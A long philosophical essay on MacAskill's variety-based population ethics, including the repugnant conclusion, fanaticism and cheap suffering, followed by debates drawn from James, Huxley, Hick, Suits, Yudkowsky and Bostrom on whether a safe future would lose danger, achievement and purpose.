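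Rejecting the total view isn't enough to avoid this conclusion, because Parfit could also reach it through steps that look harmless. Suppose a first world has a billion people with welfare of 100. In a second world, those people are at 101, and there are also a quadrillion people at 0.001. The original people are better off and the added lives are worth living, so the second world seems no worse than the first. In a third world, the same people as in the second are all at 0.002. Total and average welfare are higher and there is no inequality, so the third world seems better than the second, even though everyone's life in it is barely worth living.

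MacAskill rejects the second step. The original billion included people who were deeply in love or absorbed in great work, and lives like that can't have a welfare of 0.002. Levelling everyone down therefore removes those types of life, and the principle that favours higher and more equal welfare applies only when the types stay the same.

This also requires what he calls low-welfare confinement, the assumption that the best world made up entirely of barely good lives is worth less than the best world made up of better ones. Diminishing returns don't guarantee that. Suppose the toy version has ten types of excellent life, which together can never be worth more than 10. If there are eleven types of barely good life, enough of those lives will together be worth more than 10, and the repugnant conclusion follows again. Lammens calls the assumption an ad hoc patch, and thinks mediocre lives could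 just as easily come in more varieties than excellent ones. A commenter on MacAskill's replies adds that there might be enough different experiences for $10^{20}$ distinct, barely good lives to outweigh ten million superb ones.

MacAskill's first defence is that only variety worth having should count, and that our horror at the repugnant conclusion is evidence that drab variety isn't worth much. This is consistent, but it assumes what it is meant to show. His second defence is that some experiences, such as creative insight or awe, can't exist in a barely good form, while few experiences exist *only* in that form. This gives the assumption some independent support for single experiences, but it works less well for whole lives, because a life of ecstasy and agony could be extremely varied and still be barely good overall. If experiences are the units, the theory implies that enough of these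 "rollercoaster" lives would be better than a world of excellent ones. MacAskill doesn't find this version repugnant, and he is commissioning research on whether other people do.

The escape is also more limited than it sounds. MacAskill claims that *some* world of excellent lives is better than any world of barely good ones, but Homogeneity need not be such a world. In the toy version, enough barely good lives of three types would be worth nearly 3, which is more than any number of copies of a single excellent life, since those can never be worth more than 1 in total.

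### Why there should be a ceiling

The limit on value also matters for gambles. In this debate, fanaticism is the view that for any guaranteed good outcome and any probability, however small, some prize is big enough that you should give up the guarantee for that chance of winning it. The total view leads to fanaticism if you also maximise expected value, because the prize can always be bigger.

The usual argument for fanaticism goes by small steps. A 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare seems better than a sure thing, and a slightly smaller chance of a hundred times as much seems better again. After 50,000 such trades, the chance of getting anything is about one in five sextillion ($5\times10^{21}$). In the toy version, starting from 100 lives of one type, the first two trades are worth making but the third isn't, because going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 adds less expected value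 than the extra 0.1% risk of getting nothing takes away.

More generally, if the best possible world is worth $V_{max}$, a guaranteed outcome worth $V(B)$ is better than any all-or-nothing gamble whose chance of success is below $V(B)/V_{max}$. The theory therefore rules out fanaticism in principle, but if the guaranteed outcome is far below the maximum, a gamble that is very unlikely to succeed can still be better. MacAskill suspects that a near-perfect world would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If a world has reached only a trillionth of the maximum, a one in a hundred billion chance of near-perfection would be worth more than the certainty of keeping that world.

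Each extra copy could also add less value than the last without the total having a ceiling. Schwitzgebel prefers a version in which the value of each rerun doesn't shrink towards zero, so endless repetition would be infinitely good. Or $n$ copies might be worth the logarithm of $n+1$, which grows ever more slowly but without limit. On that formula, about 26 billion copies of one life would be worth as much as ten types of ten lives each, and any larger number would be worth more. Enough copying could then make up for any lack of variety, and a big enough prize would again justify any gamble.

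MacAskill gives two reasons for the ceiling. There are only so many kinds of good thing to bring about, and some worlds are so varied that no number of copies of one life would be better. The first is plausible if the map is finite. The second is hard to accept in small cases. In the toy version, twenty lives, two of each of ten types, are worth 1.67, which is more than any number of copies of a single life. Many people would surely prefer a trillion excellent lives to twenty, even if the trillion were copies. Replacing the 10 with a huge number turns the twenty lives into a vast population, which is easier to accept, but beyond some point extra people living wonderful lives still add almost nothing.

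### What a copy could complain of

Counting copies for less looks unfair to them. One commenter on MacAskill's replies writes that even if a clone had enjoyed the same experience last week, "you can't take that away from me". On the saturation view, a copy's welfare is as high as the original's, and only its contribution to the value of the world is smaller. But a theory of the world's value is supposed to guide choices, so a copy might lose out when people act on this one.

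The philosopher Elliott Thornley frames the complaint as a Pareto objection, since moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and the gain in variety benefits nobody. MacAskill first replies that his claim is about the pattern of the whole world, and that strict Pareto would also rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge beyond what they do for people. His second reply returns to the case of a single life. If you choose a varied life over your best moment repeated, some of your moments are less good than they could have been, but that is no ground for complaint because the life as a whole is richer. This reply is weaker because a moment belongs to a person who also enjoys the rest of the life, whereas someone in Variety who could have been better off gains nothing from the lives of strangers.

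*The Reified Referent*, a later critique, tests the first reply on two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, one person has a foot massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In the second world, both have the meal. All the experiences are equally good. The critique argues that neither person has any reason to prefer one world, so calling the first better means inventing an onlooker who would be bored by two meals. It concedes that nobody experiences a sum of welfare either, but holds that adding only counts what individuals feel. A commenter replies that the choice to add is also made from outside those individuals' experiences. As with the blarghs in the capsule, the dispute is about whether a world can be better without being better for anyone, which the formula can't settle.

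Another commenter on the critique defends discounting exact copies. The commenter asks who benefits from an extra copy, since nothing in an experience reveals which copy is having it. MacAskill tried to build the theory on a similar idea, that identical experiences are really one experience, but gave it up because it implied that the best future would contain vast numbers of nearly identical lives, each with a background object in a slightly different colour. He wanted to avoid that kind of monotony.

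Rescue cases illustrate the unfairness. A commenter on *Population ethics and the value of variety* asks whether we should save eleven identical people or ten different ones. In the toy version, the eleven are worth 0.52 and the ten 0.91 when each group is valued by itself. If a trillion replaces the 10 in the toy version, the eleven are worth more. In a similar case from Livermore, a medicine can save either some members of a small group with a rare culture or the same number from a large, homogeneous one. He suggests that equal respect for people who already exist may outweigh diversity there, and that diversity might carry more weight in decisions about who will be born. MacAskill limits the problem differently, leaning towards treating experiences as the units, partly because counting whole lives would favour people with unusual lives over people with common ones, even when the latter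 were worse off.

The value of a life would also depend on people with no connection to it. Whether it is good to create a happy community could depend on how many similar communities existed in ancient Egypt, or exist now around distant stars. MacAskill replies that this matters only when the lives are very similar and extremely numerous. If trillions of perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, he says, making something new instead would seem quite reasonable. Tobias Häberli thinks MacAskill can't dismiss cases with huge numbers so easily, since the repugnant conclusion also involves huge numbers.

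If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every type of life may already exist infinitely often, and then nothing we do could add value. MacAskill accepts that this may be our situation. He leans towards a version that uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so another good life would still make the world infinitesimally better. The total view has a similar problem in an infinite universe, because adding a finite amount to an infinite sum leaves the sum unchanged.

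### Who draws the map

The theory depends on which lives count as similar. MacAskill leaves open whether distances on the map reflect anything beyond our moral judgments, and for now treats them as whatever mathematical structure produces a plausible theory. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a theorist who draws the map to fit his intuitions will get the results he wants. That objection is fair if the map is supposed to prove that uniformity is bad, but it matters less if the aim is to find out whether someone who already believes this can hold a consistent set of views.

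Livermore looks for a more independent measure and borrows one from the economist Martin Weitzman. You start with one member of a group, keep adding whichever remaining member is closest to those already chosen, and sum the distances. To apply this to experiences, we would need a number for how far apart they are. Livermore thinks we can rank some cases, since a horse's experience is surely closer to a cat's than to an octopus's, but a ranking doesn't give us those numbers.

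It also matters whether the map is of lives or of experiences. Livermore imagines three people, Abe, Betty and Caleb, and three equally good experiences, X, Y and Z. In one world, each person has X, then Y, then Z. In the other, Abe has X, Y and Z, Betty has X, Y and Y, and Caleb has X, Z and Z. Each experience occurs three times in both worlds, so the worlds tie if the map is of experiences. If it is of lives, the first world is completely uniform and the second is varied. Livermore prefers to map lives, because a person's experiences are so closely connected that they are hard to separate.

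On the version MacAskill prefers, it is no loss in itself if everyone lives the same life, provided that life contains enough kinds of experience. No single life could contain trillions of trillions of them, so people in a very large civilisation would still have to live differently to cover them all. One reader replied to MacAskill that if good relationships require people who differ, the smallest thing worth copying is a whole community. The reader doesn't find a universe of copies of an improved Earth obviously worse than a more varied one.

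### Suffering that stops counting

MacAskill considers the treatment of bad lives the biggest problem for his theory. By default, the badness of suffering has diminishing returns and a limit, just as the value of happiness does. A hell in which everyone suffers a different torture is then worse than one in which everyone suffers the same torture to the same degree. He has a weak intuition that this is right, and Baum and Owe likewise tentatively prefer a single kind of pain in the capsule.

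But if repeated suffering counts for less and less, adding more of it can make almost no difference to the total. In the toy version, a thousand people suffering the same torture contribute −0.990, and two thousand contribute −0.995. Torturing a thousand more people lowers the total by about 0.005, while one happy life of a new type adds 0.09, so doing both would *improve* the world. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem. A commenter on his replies points to factory farming, where enormous numbers of animals suffer in similar ways, and infers that their suffering would count for less than many people now assume. MacAskill responds by setting the limit so far away that the discount would become noticeable only with astronomical numbers of near-copies. The suffering of today's farm animals would then probably keep nearly all its weight, but in a larger future, additional suffering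 could still count for almost nothing.

Livermore applies diversity only to good experiences, so that each instance of suffering counts in full, however common it is. MacAskill finds the consequences unacceptable. If badness has no limit while goodness does, some amount of suffering is so great that even a tiny chance of it outweighs a near-certain utopia. This is again a form of fanaticism, now about preventing harm. A large enough number of lives that are only just not worth living would also outweigh any number of blissful ones.

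In his published replies, MacAskill suggests treating all suffering as a single type, so that a varied hell is no worse than a uniform one. If the total badness of suffering still has a limit, this worsens the problem that additional suffering counts for less. Under the default version, a new torture counts for less only if similar tortures already exist, but if all suffering is of one type, any existing suffering makes it count for less.

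## The case that life needs danger and struggle

In the 1890s, the American philosopher and psychologist William James went to a summer assembly on Chautauqua Lake in New York State for a day and stayed for a week, spellbound. *What Makes a Life Significant* (1899) describes the assembly as a town of many thousands of people, with a college, a chorus of seven hundred voices, every kind of sport, daily lectures and constantly running soda fountains. It had no infectious disease, poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. Yet when James left, he caught himself saying "Ouf! what a relief!" and wishing for something savage to restore the balance, even if it were as bad as an Armenian massacre.

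His reaction puzzled him, because Chautauqua had achieved on a small scale what civilisation was supposed to be aiming for. He decided the town lacked "precipitousness", by which he meant strength, effort, intensity and danger. Nobody there seemed at risk of dying, and nothing showed that anyone had ever had to fight for what they enjoyed. Worse, he thought the rest of the world was gradually becoming an enormous Chautauqua.

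James changed his mind on the train to Buffalo, when he saw a workman high up on the edge of an unfinished iron building. He realised that he had been mourning heroism as though it existed only in romances, while miners, firemen and sailors needed courage every day. For a time he thought, like Tolstoy, that only the virtue of manual workers was real. He then tested this idea against an account by Walter Wyckoff, who had taken a job as an unskilled labourer demolishing buildings at West Point. Wyckoff's gang took no pride in the work, did as little of it as they could, and led what Wyckoff called "hard, barren, hopeless lives".

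James argues that dirt, poverty and exhaustion can't be what made the labourers' lives barren, because we admire explorers, soldiers and missionaries who put up with the same or worse. He thinks most of the labourers lacked an ideal. But ideals without effort are no better, since any daydreamer has plenty of them. He concludes that a significant life combines an ideal, which must be new to the person who holds it, with the courage and endurance to pursue it.

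On this view struggle alone is worth little, and James concludes that no change in outward conditions could take away the chance of a significant life. He may have been too confident, since he was thinking mainly of changes in how society distributes wealth, and his formula still requires "some man's or woman's pains". He also quotes, with approval, Fitzjames Stephen's image of future people who pass through life like passengers on a ship so large that they never feel the sea. Stephen doubted that they would know the ocean as well as those who had crossed it in small boats.

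### A climber and a hidden net

If a woman climbs a high cliff without a rope, people could value the danger for at least four reasons. They might think that danger is good in itself, or that it is part of some other good, such as courage, which could not exist without it. They might think that it will build her character. Or they might just find it exciting to watch.

Now suppose that someone has hung an invisible net below her and nobody will ever find out. The spectators are as thrilled as before, and the climb does as much for her character. If danger is good in itself, the net has made the world a little worse. The net's effect on goods that partly consist of danger is harder to judge. She needed just as much nerve, so the net doesn't seem to have made her less brave. But if her goal was to climb the cliff at the risk of her life, she hasn't achieved it.

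The four reasons also have different implications for a safe world. Films could supply the excitement, and some safer kind of training might build the character. But if danger is part of a good, removing the danger destroys that good, and we have to ask how much it was worth. If danger is good in itself, every safety measure, even a seat belt, removes some of that good.

### Watching from a distance

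James's relief at leaving Chautauqua is mostly evidence that danger is exciting to watch. He says the danger and strain he missed there are what interest "the looker-on at life", and that on the train to Buffalo he realised he had been looking at life as a remote spectator. This had made him overlook courage in front of him. He came to think that even the people at Chautauqua must have had some inner stress, and strength they would show if needed. Being a spectator also let him wish for a massacre for the sake of his mood, though Armenians would have been the victims. Someone who finds a safe future boring to imagine should therefore ask whether the people living in it would be bored.

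The crowd in Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* are spectators too. They are waiting in a market place to see a tightrope walker when the prophet Zarathustra arrives and warns them about the "last human being", usually known in English as the last man. Last men have left the cold regions. They work only for entertainment, and take a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams. Nobody is rich or poor, and nobody wants to rule. They all want the same things, and anyone who feels differently goes to the madhouse voluntarily. Zarathustra means this to be repulsive, but the crowd begs him to turn them into last men. They want to be comfortable themselves while they watch someone else take risks. When the tightrope walker falls, Zarathustra stays with him as he dies, and tells him that there is nothing contemptible in having made danger his vocation.

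Zarathustra despises the last men because they no longer long for anything beyond themselves and can't even feel contempt for what they are, not simply because they are safe. He wants humanity to give way to something higher, the "overman", and compares humanity to a rope leading there over an abyss, so the danger comes with pursuing that goal. This is closer to James's final view, that effort needs an ideal, than to his first reaction on leaving Chautauqua. Zarathustra's complaint would not count against a safe society whose members worked hard at something great, if such a society is possible.

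Zarathustra also gives people who like his description of the last men little reason to change their minds. Last men are content, they make up their quarrels quickly, and he admits that they live longest. Someone who thinks only welfare matters could reasonably side with the crowd.

### The right to be unhappy

The Savage in Huxley's *Brave New World* comes closest to valuing danger in itself. He complains to Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers of the painless civilisation, that "nothing costs enough here", and tells him about a girl whose suitors had to spend a morning hoeing her garden while magic flies and mosquitoes bit them. Only one man could stand it, and he got the girl. Mond answers that in civilised countries men can have girls without hoeing, and that the flies are long gone. He calls heroism a symptom of political inefficiency, because people need it only when conditions are unstable.

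Mond does think people need the *feeling* of danger. Once a month, everyone must take a treatment called Violent Passion Surrogate, which floods the body with adrenaline and has all the invigorating effects of fear and rage. If danger mattered only for its effect on the body, this would be a perfect substitute. The Savage rejects it because he likes the inconveniences it removes. He wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond says the Savage is claiming the right to be unhappy, and adds the right to grow old and ugly, to go hungry, to have syphilis, cancer and typhoid, and to suffer unspeakable pain. After a long silence, the Savage says he claims all of these rights.

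Danger was only one of the six things the Savage had asked for, and nobody has to catch typhoid to have poetry or freedom. He can also accept these risks only for himself. A child with cancer has claimed no such right, and a society that kept the disease so that people like the Savage could face it would be imposing it on everybody else. Huxley wrote in a later foreword that the story's most serious defect was that it gave the Savage only two options, an insane life in Utopia or a primitive one in an Indian village.

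It is hard to find a convincing example of danger that is good in itself. Suppose gas leaks under a sleeping town and drifts away before morning, and nobody ever knows. The townspeople were in great danger, but it isn't clear what could have been good about that. The Savage's story about the garden suggests that he cares about devotion instead. The hoeing proved the young man's devotion to the girl, and it could not have done so if it had been easy. This is a claim about what devotion consists of, and it is much more plausible than the claim that danger is good in itself.

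### What achievement and courage are made of

The philosopher Gwen Bradford makes a similar claim about achievement. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), a summary of her book *Achievement*, she defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product need not be valuable. Being at the top of Mount Everest is worth nothing in itself, but climbing there is a great achievement, while getting there by helicopter is hardly one. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, though not for most people. Bradford argues that difficulty is valuable because it is good for human beings to exercise their characteristic capacities. One of these is the will, which difficult tasks exercise the most.

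An obvious objection is that we would then have a reason to wash our clothes by hand. Bradford more or less accepts this. People choose hobbies like baking bread and brewing beer for their own sake, even when they could easily buy better bread and beer. But we usually have stronger reasons to do something else, such as raising a family, which is often a greater achievement than washing clothes by hand.

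If Bradford is right, a world where everything was easy would have no achievements. But her theory gives almost no support to the claim that life needs danger. Her examples include winning at chess, baking a soufflé and growing a bonsai tree, which all carry little danger. On her theory, a rope makes a climb less of an achievement only if it makes the climb easier, perhaps because the climber has less fear to master.

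Other philosophers doubt that even effort is essential. Hirji (2019), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, objects that Bradford focuses too narrowly on the will, and that an activity can be an achievement by fully exercising other human capacities. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* keeps difficulty but measures it by how hard other people would have to work to compete, so a virtuoso who plays effortlessly still achieves something. All three accounts leave room for achievement in a safe world, as long as some things remain hard to do well. Whether games and other invented challenges would be enough is a further question.

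The argument that certain goods require danger itself, or real harm, comes mostly from theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good and all-powerful God would allow evil. In *Philosophy of Religion* (1963), John Hick imagines a paradise where nobody can get hurt. A murderer's knife turns to paper, a robbed bank fills up with money again, and a climber who falls floats to the ground. Nobody needs to work or needs help. Hick argues that courage would have no point there, and that people could not form the idea of kindness or unselfishness. He concludes that this world, however pleasant, would be the worst possible one for developing a moral character.

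Hick's paradise is safe because God keeps suspending the laws of nature, which causes some of its defects. For instance, Hick points out that nobody there could do science. In a society made safe by technology, the laws of nature would still hold, and engineers would rely on them. People would also still need one another to some extent. A friend could be lonely, ashamed, or in love with someone who didn't love her back. There would be fewer occasions for courage than for kindness, because people can be kind about small troubles, while courage seems to need something worth being afraid of.

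In *The Problem of Evil* (1995), Richard Swinburne argues that people have much responsibility for each other only if they can do each other serious harm. Someone who can give you a camcorder or withhold it, but can't hurt you, stunt your growth or limit your education, has very little responsibility for you. Similarly, a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one, but steps in the moment anything goes wrong, has not really handed over the job. Swinburne thinks a God who allowed only minor harms would have made a "toy-world", in which things matter, but not very much.

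He also considers something like the hidden net. God could have made a world in which other people only *appeared* to be in pain, and our choices to help them would have shown just as much commitment to the good. Swinburne replies that we would then have no real responsibility for anyone, and that God would be deceiving us. So on his own account, it is mainly responsibility for others, more than the strength of our moral commitment, that requires their suffering to be real. (Bearing one's own pain bravely also requires real pain, of course.)

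Swinburne is right that responsibility requires the power to do harm, but it is less clear that we should want more responsibility. The few people who can launch nuclear weapons have more of it, in this sense, than almost anyone in history, and hardly anybody thinks this is a reason to keep the weapons. Swinburne agrees that there is a limit to the suffering God could justify, but he sets it high enough to allow for the Black Death and the slave trade. Someone could accept everything he says about toy-worlds and still set the limit much lower. Parents in a world without disease or poverty would still have a serious responsibility, because they could neglect their children or bring them up to be cruel.

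### The people whom hardship destroys

Hick also thinks that hardship builds character, and that virtue we have earned is worth more than virtue we were born with. Psychologists can test the first claim, but the second is a judgment of value. *Soul-making and social progress* (Hemmingsen, 2019) quotes Hick's admission that he cannot establish it by argument and can only hope that other people will share it. Many people admire someone who has become patient through years of grief more than someone who was always patient. But parents who could give a child a patient temperament would hardly withhold it so that the child could earn it.

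Hemmingsen argues that Hick's view commits him to opposing social progress. If people need adversity to earn their virtue, then a society that could abolish crime and disease ought to leave some of each in place, which seems perverse. That conclusion also seems to conflict with the virtues themselves, since a compassionate doctor wants the disease gone. Hick could reply that some adversity will always remain, and Hemmingsen suggests that everyday conflicts between people might even become more common once nobody had to worry about food or muggers. But if that remaining adversity is enough for people to earn their virtue, God could have put us in the safer society from the start.

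Progress may mean that people begin life with better characters. Suppose moral character is scored from 0, complete immaturity, to 100, perfection, and a better society lets its children start at 10 instead of 0. If the ten unearned points make their virtue less valuable, Hick should oppose this kind of progress. If the points don't, Hemmingsen asks why God didn't start everyone one step from perfection. That question is a problem only for theists. Someone who is just planning for a safe future can accept that a head start doesn't make virtue less valuable, and give children the best start possible.

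Hardship also ruins people. Hemmingsen remarks in a footnote that much suffering seems to work against moral growth, and Wyckoff's labourers are a mild example. Swinburne answers that people who suffer are at least of use to others, which is a great good for them even if they never know about it. The starving give the rich a chance to become generous, and a death in a train crash may lead to better signals. He thinks that if we had to choose, before birth, between a few minutes of drug-induced bliss that affects nobody and a few minutes of pain, like that of childbirth, that does great good to people not yet born, we should choose the pain.

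Perhaps we should, but the example gives us a choice that the starving didn't have. Swinburne sees this difficulty and says that nobody may let a stranger suffer for someone else's good. Only a parent, or a being who is like a parent to us, has any such right. He adds that even God must give each person more than he takes, and must make up for a bad life after death. Hick, in *Evil and the Infinite Future Good* (1966), also relies on the afterlife, writing that if any lives are finally wasted, then God is either not perfectly loving or not in full control.

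These conditions make it very hard to use either theodicy as an argument for keeping danger in the world. Governments and engineers are strangers to most of the people whose lives they affect, though whoever creates a future civilisation could be seen as a sort of parent to the people born in it, with some right to let them suffer a little for their own good or for one another's. Even then, no planner can compensate a child who dies in agony at six.

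### If heaven is safe

Religious defenders of struggle face another problem, because heaven is supposed to be better than earth but has no danger. Philosophers have mostly discussed this in connection with freedom. Nagasawa, Oppy and Trakakis (2004), in *Salvation in Heaven?*, call it the Problem of Heaven, and *Evil, Freedom and Heaven* (2017) presents it as a dilemma. If people in heaven are free and never do wrong, then freedom doesn't require evil. If they aren't free, then freedom isn't valuable enough to make us better off, since heaven is better than earth without it. The theologian Randal Rauser, in *Does heaven lose morally significant freedom and is that a problem* (2021), accepts that heaven has no room for morally significant freedom. A defender of struggle could likewise accept that heaven has no room for courage, but would then have to admit that the best possible life can lack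 it.

Pawl and Timpe (2013), in *Heavenly Freedom*, argue instead that people in heaven cannot do wrong because of the characters they have freely formed, and that a limit they have put on themselves does not make them unfree. On this view, a person needs to have struggled, but the struggle does not have to go on forever to have value. Swinburne likewise says that God would be mad to allow endless suffering for the sake of endless chances to serve.

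This reply would apply to the people who build a safe world, because they would have struggled to get there. But their great-grandchildren would be like people born in heaven, and it is hard to say exactly what they would lack. Hick suggests that the journey to heaven may be so long that people there completely forget their earthly lives. A woman who had forgotten everything would feel and act just like someone created that morning with the same character. Hick has to say that her virtue is still worth more because she once earned it, but he gives no reason that would persuade someone who doesn't already agree.

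### An army against nature

If a person needs to struggle only for a time, a society could set aside a few years for it. James proposed something like this in *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910). He begins with the American Civil War as an example of how people can treasure what came out of a hardship without wanting to repeat it. Hardly any Americans, he says, would vote to erase the war from history and replace it with a peaceful settlement, but none would start another to gain a similar heritage.

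James was a pacifist, but he thought other pacifists missed the point when they described the horrors of war to militarists, who already knew about them and thought war was worth it. Militarists feared a soft, aimless peace, a "sheep's paradise", and James partly shared the fear. He wrote that human life with no use for hardihood "would be contemptible". He counted courage, discipline and the surrender of private interest among the permanent human goods, but denied that only war could produce them.

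Instead of military service, James wanted to draft all young people for some years into an army against nature. They would mine coal, join fishing fleets in December, build the frames of skyscrapers, and wash dishes and windows. He thought this would be fairer than the existing arrangement, in which some people did only hard labour and others did none, and that because the work was temporary, it would not degrade the rest of anyone's life. *The military spirit and pragmatism*, in The Spectator, observed that the rich young man who goes abroad to rough it would instead have to drive a dust-cart, a job no more disgusting and much more useful. Fischer (2018), in *The Moral Equivalent of War*, finds that James's idea was a minor variation on themes common at the time.

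James's plan removes the killing but keeps much of the danger. Miners and winter fishermen die at work, and his conscripts could not refuse to go, although he would let them choose among the jobs. The plan also depends on there being work that somebody has to do, and James assumed that nature would always make such work necessary. In a safe world, machines would do the mining and fishing, and young people who went down a pit would be like Bradford's hobbyist with the washboard. They could still work as hard as any miner, but they would no longer be doing it to keep other people warm, and by James's own account effort without an ideal is not enough.

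## The case that a safe world can keep challenge and purpose

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argues that if machines ever free people from all work, people will spend their lives playing games, and that no better life is possible. The book's hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who starves after playing all summer while the ant works, and Suits sides with him. If people in a safe world mined coal by hand for the love of it, when machines could do the job in a minute, Suits would have called that a game too.

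### Unnecessary obstacles

Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Thomas Hurka breaks the full definition into three parts in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*. Players pursue a goal that makes sense apart from the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there by hand. Players accept the rules because the rules make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine isn't playing. Mountaineers are playing, because they choose to climb when they could hire a helicopter.

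In Suits's utopia, machines that respond to thoughts supply anything people want. People have also solved all their personal problems, know everything there is to know, and need no government (Yorke 2019, *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*). Suits thinks they would then have nothing to do. Love and friendship would dwindle, and art would disappear, because nobody would have any hopes, fears or defeats for it to express. He thinks games would bring all of this back. Suits says Alexander the Great, after running out of worlds to conquer, could have given the world back and started again, as chess players set up the pieces for another game. A utopian might build a house by hand because carpentry takes skill, or investigate a scientific question whose answer is already on file.

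Andrew Holowchak objects that ordering dinner by telepathy is still a means to an end, and Yorke adds that playing games to escape boredom is too. Yorke's point is more serious, because if games were good only as a cure for boredom, a pill that cured it would work just as well. Suits therefore needs a reason to think games are good in themselves.

### Seventeen points for a summit

Hurka gives two reasons, though he doesn't agree with Suits that games are the best thing in life. The first is that difficult activities are good. Bradford explained their value by the effort of will they take, but Hurka explains it by how their parts fit together. He gives each goal a person achieves one point, plus one more for each smaller goal that served as a means to it.

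In Hurka's scoring scheme, an achievement earns one point, plus one for each earlier achievement it depended on. Suppose a climber hauls up food and tents to set up a high camp, fixes ropes and ladders to open a route, and uses both the camp and the route to reach the summit. The four small jobs earn one point each, the camp and the route earn three each, and the summit earns seven, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated achievements would earn only 7, and a helicopter passenger who reaches the same summit earns 1. Hurka admits that the numbers are artificial, and his scheme doesn't cover everything people admire in sport. For example, it can't explain why a weightlifter's brute strength seems worth more than winning a pie-eating contest.

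His second reason is that it is good to love a good thing for what makes it good. Someone who plays for the sake of the game loves its difficulty, so she does something good and also has a good attitude to it. A professional golfer who cares only about the money does something good but lacks that attitude.

One objection is that a life of games would be trivial, because getting a ball into a hole is worth nothing. Hurka partly agrees. He thinks we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Tiger Woods, even if what they did was equally hard, because Mandela's success did so much good. If people could cure any disease by pushing a button, someone could still go through every step of a doctor's work as a game, but she wouldn't be saving anyone who would otherwise have stayed ill. Hurka concludes that Suits's utopia would lack an important good, though it might still be better on balance than any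 world that had it. That seems reasonable, because preserving this good would require leaving people ill.

Suits expected some of his utopians to reject a life of games. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, quotes the end of the story, where they decide that if their lives are merely games, those lives are "scarcely worth living". They convince themselves, and then everyone else, that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, and they ban the machines. After a while, everybody thinks of carpentry as vital work. Mitchell takes this as a comment on how easily the line between work and play can move. The story is also awkward for Suits, because people who had the ideal life could not bear to know that it consisted of games. Few chess players today despair because chess is only a game, but they also have rent to pay and parents to look after, so they don't need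 chess to justify their whole lives.

Another difficulty is knowing what games the utopians would play. Suits urges us to invent wonderful games for them but never describes one. He concedes that they could play bridge but not poker, since nobody could win or lose money that mattered. Yorke argues that people who knew everything would find chess as dull as we find noughts and crosses, and that their culture would be so unlike ours that we can't know what they would enjoy. On this argument, we have no reason to believe that playing their games is the ideal life. The argument works against Suits's utopia because everyone there is practically omniscient. But people in a merely safe world wouldn't need to be omniscient, even if their machines could find the best move in a game. Computers have played chess better than any human since the 1990s, and people still play it.

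### Blisters without wheelchairs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, thinks a good future needs more than a supply of good games. In a series of essays called Fun Theory, condensed in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), he asks what a world would have to be like for people to want to live there. He says we should judge such a world by what an ordinary day is like once everyone is used to it, not by how people feel when they first hear the good news. "You'll never have to work again" sounds wonderful to an exhausted peasant, for example, but he would eventually get used to not working.

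Yudkowsky doesn't want to abolish work. Making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, and he thinks the same is true of life, so people should get rid of drudgery in order to make room for better challenges. They also need new experiences, and how many they need depends on how fast they learn. Someone who sees the pattern behind a hundred puzzles after solving three will find the other ninety-seven boring. Becoming more intelligent therefore uses up novelty faster, but it also opens up challenges that a person couldn't have understood before. Yudkowsky wants people's intelligence to grow fast enough for them to make sense of their old experiences, but slowly enough for them to get used to their new abilities. (This is a worry about boredom within one life, whereas the saturation view discounts similar lives even if nobody is bored.)

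What people do should also have lasting consequences. Yudkowsky says that playing one marvellous video game after another does not make a life story. A commenter objects that players could learn from each game, talk about it afterwards, and compete or cooperate in it. The commenter has a point, because two people who become friends in a game are still friends when it ends. But then their lives get continuity from the friendship, not from anything they built or won in the game.

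Yudkowsky wants a world with stable rules that apply to everyone, unlike Hick's painless paradise, where God kept stepping in to save people from their mistakes. He thinks whoever designs the world should take great care over the rules, then let people plan their own lives without managing them individually. He would also leave some pain in it, while removing the kind that ruins people. Someone who touched a hot stove would get a blister, but nobody would spend the rest of their life in a wheelchair because they looked away for two seconds. He insists only that stories need some pain, and doesn't rule out abolishing it altogether in reality.

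That last qualification applies to much of Fun Theory. Yudkowsky is partly giving advice to novelists, and people enjoy reading about trouble they would hate to have. His laws are plausible guesses about what makes life enjoyable, but the fact that stories need conflict is poor evidence that people need it in their lives.

He also says that a challenge feels less real when there is a way to bypass it, even to people who always refuse the shortcut. This threatens Suits's whole solution, because people in Suits's utopia can always take the shortcut with a thought.

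### When exercise has no point

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose needs human effort and people can redesign their own bodies and minds. In an interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he compares practical needs, such as paying the rent and brushing our teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton. They give our lives a shape, and without them we might turn into contented "pleasure blobs".

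Greed wouldn't restore the need to work. If two billionaires each want the biggest yacht in the world, no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. But if machines do everything better and more cheaply than people, neither can get a bigger yacht by working.

Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia* explains that Bostrom calls the loss of our jobs "shallow redundancy" and thinks we could deal with it by developing a culture of leisure, in which people learned to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. "Deep redundancy" would be harder to deal with because it affects leisure as well. Most people who jog do it partly to keep fit, but tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept. Students could learn a language by having a machine edit their brains. According to Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, parents who insisted on raising a child themselves would be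 doing some harm if the child would be better off with an artificial nanny who had exactly the right flaws. Even lying on a beach would be unnecessary, The Independent notes, because brain implants could supply the satisfaction.

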